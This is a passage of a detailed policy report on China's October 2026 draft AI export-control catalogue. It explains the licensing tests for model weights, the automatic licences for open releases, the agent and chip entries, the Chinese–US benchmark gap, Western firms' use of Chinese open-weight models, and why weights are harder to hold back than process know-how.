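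Peng called the work an academic exploration and said the government had not adopted it, according to a South China Morning Post report that The Star carried. Trivium still expects it to inform high-level debate. Record China's *Countering the U.S., Chinese Think Tank Publishes List of 63 Export-Controlled Technologies* (2026) puts solar cells, rare-earth recovery and satellite quantum communication in the top group. The ministries proposed the solar controls seven months after the paper appeared. The top group's AI example, small computers that run AI on site, was a less accurate forecast, because the October draft also covers the largest models.

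## What would the October 2026 draft do to model weights?

Under the October 2026 draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to send the weights of its largest or most capable models abroad, but it would get one automatically if it published the weights for anyone to download. It could not export models trained on China's most sensitive data at all. Most Chinese models would stay outside the catalogue. The draft would therefore do little to stop open-weight releases as long as officials keep granting the automatic licences.

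### The talks of June and July

In June and early July 2026, MOFCOM held private meetings with leading AI companies about limiting foreign access to China's best models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources, lists Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai among the companies present. Officials from the NDRC, which had ordered the Manus sale undone in April, also attended. The participants discussed limits on both open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models.

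One of the people said officials had also discussed making any leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. The October announcement contains neither measure; it covers only the catalogue and the registration of exports.

During the same period, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May separately proposed sorting models into three tiers. Basic open-source tools would require a simple filing, and more advanced technology would require a security review. The most sensitive frontier models could not be released publicly or used outside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Reuters could not find out how the limits discussed with the companies would work, so it offered the proposal as a hint of what officials might do.

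The draft also has several levels of control, but it is less strict on capable models than the legal experts proposed. High capability alone means only that a model needs a licence, which is automatic if the company publishes the weights. A model or agent can be banned only if it involves sensitive data or a sensitive use.

Companies may have helped to bring this about. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, the account that also defended the Manus order, reports that work on the draft began in the first half of 2026. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions told the account that officials had kept adjusting some AI entries to follow the industry's progress, and that many of the companies' suggestions were adopted in the published version. The account did not publish the earlier wording, so outsiders can't check how much the companies gained.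 It is also linked to the state broadcaster, which gives it a reason to portray the policy as friendly to business.

### Which models need a licence?

The 23 AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The large-model entries, which matter most for weights, sort models partly by training data and partly by size and performance.

The strictest entry would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a report in a Chinese financial news outlet. China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. A model trained on "important data", the next level down, would need an export licence. Both rules would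 apply to models of any size, according to Yuyuan Tantian.

Training data can matter for exports because models memorise some of it. Researchers have recovered passages of training text from published models, so a foreigner with the weights of a model trained on state secrets might be able to extract some of those secrets. An ordinary chatbot trained on public web pages is unlikely to contain core data. Important data are a more practical concern for companies, since the category can include detailed maps and large collections of industrial or health records. A Chinese medical software firm might need a licence to install even a small diagnostic model in a Malaysian hospital if it had trained the model on patient records that officials class as important.

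A model with harmless training data still needs a licence if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used more than 10²⁶ FLOP of computing to train it;
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world at the time of export.

For such a model, the restriction covers the weights, checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and training methods. A company that publishes only the finished weights therefore still holds other restricted technology.

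Each test can cover models that the others miss. A fairly small model trained with a lot of compute could meet only the compute test. A huge but mediocre model would meet only the size test. The ranking test covers a model whose developer found a cheap way to match the leaders, as DeepSeek did in early 2025.

Like the density threshold for battery cathodes, the compute and size tests become stricter as the industry grows unless officials raise the numbers. The ranking test instead compares a model with its current competitors, so a developer whose model meets only that test could wait until ten better models exist and then export it without a licence. With new models appearing every few weeks, that might take only a few months.

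The ranking test is also the hardest to apply. MOFCOM expects exporters to judge for themselves whether their technology falls under the interim registration rules. A company knows how many parameters its model has and can estimate the compute, but before a release it can predict the model's world ranking only from its own test results. Rankings also differ between leaderboards, since one model may lead in coding and another in conversation. MOFCOM has not said in its published answers which leaderboard counts, and neither has Yuyuan Tantian. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the companies now mostly want clearer operating instructions.

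### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers, the model's active parameters and the amount of text it reads in training. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the model takes about four more.

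Only active parameters count here, because many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model sends each token through just a few of its many separate blocks. The remaining parameters take up memory but add almost nothing to the arithmetic for that token.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 167 trillion tokens, or train a model with about 556 billion active parameters on the same 30 trillion tokens.

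A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips about two months running at 40% of their top speed. American rules have used the same figure to identify very large training runs.

Chinese developers who use mixture-of-experts designs are likely to meet the size test well before the compute test. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has one trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. K2 was therefore at half the size threshold but only 3% of the compute threshold.

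The formula works best for the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now also use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. They may also use other models to generate training text. MOFCOM's published answers don't cover whether these operations count toward the threshold, which a developer close to it would need to know.

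### What counts as exporting a model?

MOFCOM's test of whether restricted technology leaves China is easy to apply to API access if the servers are in China. It is harder to apply when a Chinese company serves foreign customers from a data centre abroad, which it might do to answer faster or comply with local data laws. If Z.ai ran a restricted model in Frankfurt, putting the weights on the server there would be an export, but its German customers' requests would not be.

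According to MOFCOM, a company may qualify for an automatic licence when it deploys a restricted model on its own cloud abroad or in another setting where the risk is fairly easy to control.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users from China through an API, app, website or online software | Not a controlled export |
| Puts a lightweight version on a user's own device | Not a controlled export |
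| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Shares the model in joint research that uses foreign resources | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence, unless another exemption applies |

The exemption for users' own devices doesn't quite fit the basic test. When a lightweight version of a model runs on a phone in Brazil, its weights have left China. The ministry seems to have accepted this because a lightweight version is less capable than the full model and controlling it would hurt Chinese makers of phones, cars and appliances. It did not give a size limit for "lightweight" in its answers.

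The exemption for a company's own cloud could favour the largest firms. Alibaba owns data centres in several countries and could probably use the exemption for its Qwen models. A start-up that rents servers from an American or Singaporean provider might not qualify, although MOFCOM's wording could allow other low-risk arrangements.

All of these exemptions concern restricted models. MOFCOM's answer about APIs refers only to companies using restricted models, so it does not clearly allow foreign access to a model trained on core data. Such access would not send weights out of China either, but China also regulates the export of data, and a model that repeated passages of core data to a foreign user could breach those rules.

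### The automatic licence for open releases

MOFCOM lists open-source release first among the AI exports that would get an automatic licence. The others include joint research, work on international standards, and sending technology to computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. MOFCOM says companies in these cases could "basically" export as soon as they file. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson saying "the vast majority" of AI technologies would remain freely exportable.

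This is much lighter than the ordinary procedure, but companies would still have to tell the government about every restricted model before making it public.

It is harder to say how automatic the licence would be. China's Foreign Trade Law has long provided for automatic licences for some freely traded goods, mainly so that MOFCOM can monitor the trade. The ministry must grant these licences if the trader applies in time. The draft would use the same term for restricted technology. If officials must approve any complete filing for that technology too, the rule would be close to a notification requirement. But if they can ask questions or delay their answer, they could hold back a particular model's export without ever refusing a licence.

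The term "open source" may also cause disputes. In software it means that anyone may inspect, change and share the source code. AI companies often use it for models whose weights they publish without the training data, and some attach conditions for large commercial users. MOFCOM presumably means to include ordinary open-weight releases, since these are the main form of open AI in China. It did not say in its answers whether a company could still get an automatic licence if it banned commercial use or let only approved researchers download the weights.

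The exemption would make it easier to publish a restricted model than to supply it privately. A Chinese developer that wanted to install one at a bank in Dubai would need an ordinary licence and might wait weeks while officials examined the transfer. If it published the weights instead, it would get an automatic licence, and anyone could download them, including the bank and foreign armies. This makes little sense as a way to keep powerful models from dangerous users, but more sense if the aim is to encourage open releases while keeping control over technology that companies sell privately.

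The automatic licence is also the part of the draft that officials could most easily change to stop open releases. They could keep the three tests and remove publication from the list of exemptions. A company would then need an ordinary licence to publish a restricted model, and it would have to name a recipient. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. The draft supports that reading, though it would give officials no power over copies already abroad.

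Some destinations would also get easier terms. MOFCOM promises more support for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, need for training, sharing technology and writing rules together. The ministry says the revision does not target any country, but a preference for members would make access to Chinese technology depend partly on diplomacy.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

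Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, 40% more than the threshold, so it meets the size test whatever its ranking or training compute. It probably doesn't meet the compute test. If it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would have had to activate about 556 billion parameters per token, a fifth of its total, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. K2 activated only about 3% of its parameters.

The draft would not restrict the K3 weights that Moonshot has already published, even if K3 meets one of its tests, because it excludes technology that is already public. A company in France could keep downloading, running and modifying K3, and Moonshot would not need a licence.

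But the exclusion covers only what is public. If Moonshot kept K3's intermediate checkpoints or part of its training code private, it would need a licence to give them to a foreign partner. It could also need one if it trained a version of K3 in China for the French company. That version would have the same 2.8 trillion parameters, but its changed weights would not be public. If the French company did the extra training in France, it would not be exporting anything from China.

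The outcome for a successor would depend on how Moonshot offered it. Suppose the new model has 3 trillion parameters, Moonshot trained it on ordinary data, and the draft has become final.

Under the draft, Moonshot would have to apply for an automatic licence before publishing the weights. Once online, the weights would be public, and later transfers of the same file would need no licence. If Moonshot kept the weights in China and sold API access, it would need no export licence for the model. If it installed the model for a foreign customer without publishing it, it would have to go through the ordinary licensing procedure.

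Moonshot could also try to stay below the thresholds. A model with 1.9 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them active, and 30 trillion training tokens would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and fall below both numerical thresholds. It would need a licence only if it ranked in the world's top ten. A company might accept a slightly smaller model to avoid the paperwork, but it is unlikely to make its model worse just to lower its ranking.

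A model trained on core data would be prohibited technology, which a company may not export at all. The automatic licence is only for restricted technology, so Moonshot could not use it for such a model, and giving the model away would not avoid the ban.

### Agents, malicious code and chips

The draft also covers agents, for which the catalogue had no entry when Meta bought Manus. It would restrict the export of agents above a certain performance level and prohibit the export of high-performance agents that serve only or mainly critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A company could therefore get a licence for a powerful office assistant but not for a similar agent designed to run a power grid.

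This makes the agent entries depend partly on what the technology is for. Zhao Qiuyan, a researcher at a Chinese machinery institute, told Global Times that the draft combines regulation with end use. The catalogue has traditionally described processes, as in the entries on rare-earth separation, and left questions about users to licensing officials.

Two entries in the draft concern cyberattacks. One would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to write malicious code and change its form so that security software doesn't recognise it. The other would restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit and defenders try to repair. MOFCOM says it worries that terrorists or other hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure or military systems.

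This is a more direct safety argument than the one for controlling models by size, but the entries may be hard to apply to general models. A model that is good at programming can usually find flaws in code, and may also write malicious code if its safeguards fail. The entries would barely affect ordinary model releases if they covered only specialised tools. But if they covered any model that can do these things, a capable model could need a licence even though it met none of the three tests, or could fall under the ban. The ministry's emphasis on a limited scope suggests the narrower interpretation.

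The hardware entries cover methods for designing AI chips and for making high-speed links between chips or computers in large clusters. Global Times reports that they include designs for 2.5D and 3D AI chips and for 3D flash memory. In a 2.5D design, engineers place several chips side by side on a shared base, and in a 3D design they stack them. Both designs shorten the distance data travel.

China still needs foreign chip factories, so MOFCOM proposes an automatic licence for companies that send their chip designs abroad for production. Without it, a Chinese designer might have to apply for an ordinary licence before sending its design to a Taiwanese or South Korean factory. The draft also covers voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices.

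### Registration since October

Interim registration began on 16 October. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, licenses the technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. MOFCOM can add other cases by notice.

Publishing weights seems to count as licensing them for use abroad, though the announcement doesn't list open release as a separate case. For example, the MIT licence, which several Chinese developers have used, gives anyone in the world permission to use and change the work.

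Yuyuan Tantian reported on 23 October that two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already registered and then completed their open-source release and overseas licensing. The report did not name the models, so it is unclear which test, if any, they met. The companies may have registered as a precaution.

English-language reports made this sound more like official approval. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quoted a translation in which the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese text describes a registration followed by a release. The interim rules call for companies to submit information but include no step at which officials approve or reject the export. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' questions, and Stan's outlet had not independently verified the account.

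If the report is right, a company can complete the registration within a week even though an open release has no single recipient. That is encouraging for developers, but it isn't a test of the automatic licence, which would come into use only with the revised catalogue. The timing also suited the ministries, because foreign users were worried about losing Chinese models and the government wanted to reassure them.

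MOFCOM held a public consultation until 15 November, inviting suggestions on the list, the thresholds and the exemptions. Interim registration lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Small changes of wording can matter, as they did when the ministries altered the density test for battery cathodes. A similar change to the method of counting compute or ranking models could affect which weights need a licence, even if the 10²⁶ FLOP and top-ten criteria stayed the same.

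## How strong is China's position in AI?

Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by roughly four to eight months, and the gap in test scores widened in late 2026. Chinese developers also depend on foreign chips, but they lead the world in open-weight models, which many foreign companies have adopted because they are cheap and easy to adapt. China held a dominant share of rare earths and battery cathodes, and in each it controlled a production step that foreigners struggled to replace. The hardest step to replace in AI is chipmaking, where China is behind.

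### Test scores

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October, it moved 60% of the index to tests with private questions or unpublished answers. Models may have seen a public test's questions during training, which would inflate their scores.

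*중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported on 26 October that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3, ranked fourth in the world, three points behind the leader. A day later, on a new version of the AA evaluation, the same model scored 46, 12 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The old tests may have hidden a weakness, or the new ones may give more weight to things that American models do well. K3.1 Pro's results were uneven. It had the best score of any model on a test of work at a computer's command line, but on a similar test with scientific tasks it scored 34%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

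Since then the gap has grown because American models improved faster. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that by 8 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, while the best Chinese score was 47. The top American score had risen by seven points in little more than a month, and the top Chinese score by one. Huxiu gives the gap in January as four points, but that figure comes from an older version of the index, so part of the increase to 18 points is due to the change of tests.

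K3.1 Pro and the new MiniMax M4, both Chinese models, score 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Huxiu puts M4 in 12th place and reports that the top ten models all come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If Chinese officials used this index for the draft's top-ten test, K3.1 Pro would have met it on 26 October, but no Chinese model would have on 8 December. M4's rank also depends on how models are counted. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* page places it 41st of 99 in its price class, apparently because Artificial Analysis lists the same model several times at different settings.

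Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, shows a smaller gap. In the week of 16 to 22 November, according to IT之家's summary of the ranking, Kimi K3 was the best-placed Chinese model, in 22nd place with 1,488 points. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 26th and K3.1 Pro 29th. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527. On the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer to K3's about 56% of the time:

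1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Arena measures which answers people like, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate strong models.

Claims that China has almost caught up often cite percentages. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7% in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. Such figures can mislead when the scale has no natural zero. For example, K3's Arena score was 2.6% below the leader's, yet 21 models ranked above it.

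### Months behind

The gap can also be measured by how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Using its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Those data end around the start of 2026. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese developers may have gained ground early in the year.

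CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave a less favorable assessment. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ partly because of how the lag is measured. New models arrive at intervals, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three ways to estimate the lag. Suppose a Chinese model scores 47 in December, and the leading American models scored 44 in April and 50 in July. Measuring from the April model gives a lag of eight months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better than that one. Measuring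 from the July model gives five months, which is too short because the Chinese model is worse. Drawing a line between the two American scores gives six and a half months. scaling01 prefers this last approach, but with a smooth line fitted to all the data.

The most recent estimate of the gap in months covers only cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks and records how far they get. In July it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in this field, and in December it judged that the gap had broadly held. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new networks, although neither completed the hardest one. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*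 (2026) had placed the earlier K3 well below the leading American models.

Chinese models can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in points grows, because American models now improve more each month. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now". The lag may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, citing chip controls and an American crackdown on the copying of models.

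### The lead in open-weight models

Chinese companies lead among models that anyone can download. Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first, followed by Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The best American model, Inkling 2 Small from the start-up Thinking Machines, comes next.

Most of China's current lead over American open-weight models comes from one release, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. Its weights were not yet public when version 5 of the index appeared, and the best downloadable models then scored 32. Moonshot published the weights on 5 November, almost three weeks after interim registration began, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This raised the top score among downloadable models by about 15 points from October. MiniMax also plans to publish M4's weights within weeks, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). M4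 has 2.74 trillion parameters, which is above the draft's size threshold.

China leads in open-weight models partly because the strongest American companies don't publish the weights of their best models. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36 in October, more than any open-weight model at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have closed models that score above K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and any of them could take the lead by publishing one, though they have commercial and safety reasons not to. By contrast, a foreign magnet maker that loses access to Chinese refining can't quickly replace it, because a refinery takes years to build.

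### Who uses Chinese models?

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report says Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the previous year. Download counts are a rough guide to use, since one company may download a model once and run it for years while another's software downloads it every day.

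The three companies that the committees examined give a better idea of what the models do:

- **Airbnb** runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. They handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- **DoorDash**, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
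- **Anysphere**, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

Companies outside China also use Chinese models, usually alongside those of other suppliers. 华侨网's *真香！西方巨头悄悄换上中国AI模型，物美价廉且开放权重* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that Siemens uses models from DeepSeek, Z.ai, American developers and France's Mistral. DoorDash used a Kimi model for simpler work and kept Anthropic's Fable for the hardest. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, leading Chinese models had overtaken Claude and ChatGPT by July. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and are probably more sensitive to price than most.

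This use earns Chinese developers little. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees they had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That could change, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

### What would it cost to switch?

The committee chairs compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They warn that removing entrenched Chinese models would take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

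Evidence from the companies themselves suggests a smaller problem. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. Changing a model means testing the new one, rewriting instructions and perhaps repeating some training, but it doesn't require replacing physical equipment. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, switched from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek's, and its founder said the change saved millions of dollars. If companies can switch to Chinese models that easily, many could also switch away from them.

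A company that buys API access to a Chinese model would often get a better model for less money by switching to GPT-6.2 Sol. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the index at an average cost of $1.01 per task. MiniMax M4 ($1.74), K3.1 Pro ($3.68) and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 ($5.08) all cost more per task and score lower. M4's price per token is low, but it produces about twice as many tokens as the typical comparable model. Some American models cost far more, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which averaged $10.04 per task in October.

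A company that wants to run and modify a model on its own servers has fewer alternatives to Chinese models. The committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on both price and performance. The highest American entry in the ranking they used was tenth, behind six Chinese models. Without new Chinese models, such a company would have to accept a weaker American or European model or send its data to a closed one. It would have time to switch, because the Chinese model it had already downloaded would keep working.

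### Foreign chips

Hardware is China's weakest point in AI. Paul (2026) reports in *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware* that MiniMax designed M4 around Chinese chips, including Huawei's 950DT. That chip has 13% of the computing power of Nvidia's GB300 and half the memory. MiniMax titled its announcement "The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints".

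MiniMax reduces its need for expensive fast memory by moving most of the model's working memory for a conversation to ordinary solid-state drives. The company says M4 on the Huawei chip produces three times as much output as K3.1 on the GB300 when both run at 100 tokens a second. Because the models differ as well as the chips, the comparison mainly shows that M4 is efficient to run. It also covers only running a finished model, not training a new one, which takes huge amounts of raw computation.

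Chinese companies still want foreign chips enough to break the law to get them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought about $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Stewart also cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American lab has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. Money is part of the reason for this gap. According to The Next Web, American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's.

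Chinese developers may also depend on American models. In September 2026, three US security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run large distillation campaigns, in which a model is trained on another model's answers. If distillation accounts for much of their progress, American companies could slow them by detecting and blocking the accounts they use for it.

| Technology | China's position | What foreign users could turn to | What China needs from abroad |
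|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth refining and magnets | More than 90% of world output | A few producers, too small to replace China | Some ore |
| LFP cathodes | Almost all of world output | Nickel cathodes, at a higher price | Some lithium ore |
| Most capable AI models | About four to eight months behind | American closed models | Advanced chips, and perhaps American models' answers |
| Open-weight AI models | World lead; 41% of downloads from the main repository | Closed models, or weaker open ones | The same |

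### Which lead resembles the earlier ones?

China has no lead to protect in overall AI capability, and other countries control the bottleneck in chips. Its lead in open-weight models is the closest match to the leads it has protected with export restrictions, and most resembles its lead in LFP batteries. Carmakers chose LFP because it was cheap and good enough, and DoorDash chose Kimi for much the same reason to handle its simpler work.

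Dependence on Chinese AI models has only a limited resemblance to dependence on Chinese battery technology. Ford needed CATL's help to make LFP battery cells, and a cell factory needs new cathode powder every week. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't need help or deliveries from Alibaba. An export control would deny it the next version, and how much that matters depends on whether American companies publish models that are as good. A product built closely around one developer's models, as Anysphere's is, would be more exposed than most.

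## Can model weights be held back like processing know-how?

China can keep a model's weights at home only until someone publishes them. A ban on exporting processing know-how can still slow foreign rivals even if the know-how leaks for years, because each leak usually gives them only part of what a factory needs. Uploading a weights file once gives them the whole model. But the loss is limited to that model, and newer ones may make it much less valuable within months.

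### What the recipient gets

Process know-how is hard to transfer even when nobody is trying to stop it. The Swedish battery maker Northvolt raised billions of dollars and bought machinery from a Chinese supplier, but it had too little experience running the machines. In 2023 its main factory made less than 1% of its planned annual output of 16 gigawatt-hours of cells, and in March 2025 the company went bankrupt. Liao writes in *India's "Extractive Localization" Runs Into China's Technology Export Firewall*, a newsletter essay on Chinese heavy industry in India, that much of the real technology lies in engineers, production routines, testing systems and training. Such knowledge is called tacit because skilled people have it but can't fully write it down.

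The written part of know-how can leak. In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung researcher to seven years in prison for leaking chip technology to a Chinese company. The researcher was one of ten people indicted over memory-chip production methods that reached the Chinese chipmaker CXMT, according to Profit's *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026), a Reuters report.

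Weights contain nothing tacit. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it takes about six hours:

2.8 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 22,400 seconds

The recipient can run the file with free software and without help from Moonshot's engineers. The main obstacle is hardware. Just holding the file in memory takes 35 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, though a company can rent them by the hour.

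Having a model's weights doesn't teach someone how to train one. When DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, it explained its method in a paper but withheld the training data and code. Anyone with enough chips could run R1 immediately, but outsiders who wanted to reproduce it had to reconstruct the missing parts. Within days, Hugging Face, which runs the main repository for open models, started a public project to do so. Developers also learn from failed experiments and from keeping thousands of chips working together for weeks.

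Much of this knowledge is in documents and code, so it can be copied faster than a factory's routines. A jury in San Francisco convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Such documents could save a rival months of work, but it would still have to build and train a model.

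| | Process know-how | Training know-how | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | Engineers, plant routines, drawings | Researchers, code, data, records of experiments | A set of files |
| Time to transfer | Months or years | Days for documents, much longer for skills | Hours |
| What the recipient still needs | Equipment, materials and practice | Chips, data and skilled staff | Chips to run the model |
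| What one leak gives away | Usually a part | Usually a part | All of that model |
| How long it stays valuable | Often decades | Probably longer than any one model | Often months |

### After a release

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download by 22 October 2026, six days after the ministries published their draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). China can't recall copies already downloaded, whatever the final catalogue covers. Z.ai could take down its download page, but anyone with a copy could post it elsewhere. The company also can't repair flaws in those copies or stop the people who hold them from training the model to ignore its safeguards.

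Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models. Both companies had given outsiders copies of the weights. A Chinese company that used an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would also be giving an outsider a copy, so officials who approve such a transfer accept some risk that the weights will become public.

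Companies that keep their model weights to themselves have been better at preventing leaks. OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 for more than two years without the model's weights appearing online, even though it was among the most sought-after in the world.

Weights are easier to control than know-how in one respect. Thousands of Chinese engineers know something useful about refining rare earths or making cathodes, but only a few Chinese companies can train a leading model. The government knows which companies these are, having called several of them to meetings in June. If it forbade them to publish their weights, it would have few companies to monitor, and any breach would be obvious.

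The control would have to cover each new model, because a withheld model loses value as foreign models improve. Suppose Beijing withholds a model that scores 50 on some test, when the best foreign model available for download scores 40 and foreign developers raise that score by two points a month. After five months, foreigners can download an equally good model. Beijing can keep its advantage only if it also withholds the successors and Chinese developers stay ahead of the models that foreigners publish. By contrast, foreign companies still want the rare-earth separation methods that China has withheld since 2008.

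The danger from a model may last longer than its commercial value. Customers compare a model with its newest rivals, but an attacker only needs one that can break into a particular target. A two-year-old model could still do that if the target's owner hasn't patched the software. A single release is therefore a more lasting failure for a control meant to prevent misuse than for one meant to protect sales.

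### Selling access without the file

A developer can sell foreign customers API access to a model without exporting the model itself. The October draft leaves this route open, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. Selling access is only partly like selling magnets, because customers can stockpile magnets against a future embargo or recycle old ones. API customers keep the answers they have received, but they can't store up answers to questions they haven't asked, and the provider can cut them off at any time.

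In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. By early July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, after Anthropic added new safeguards. No government could have withdrawn and restored access in this way if the models' weights had been published.

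API access doesn't protect a model completely, because a competitor can use distillation, training its own model on the answers. DeepSeek has shown how well this can work. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, and with them it greatly improved the reasoning of much smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. If each example were 5,000 tokens long and the API charged $5 per million tokens, an outsider would pay about $20,000 for as many:

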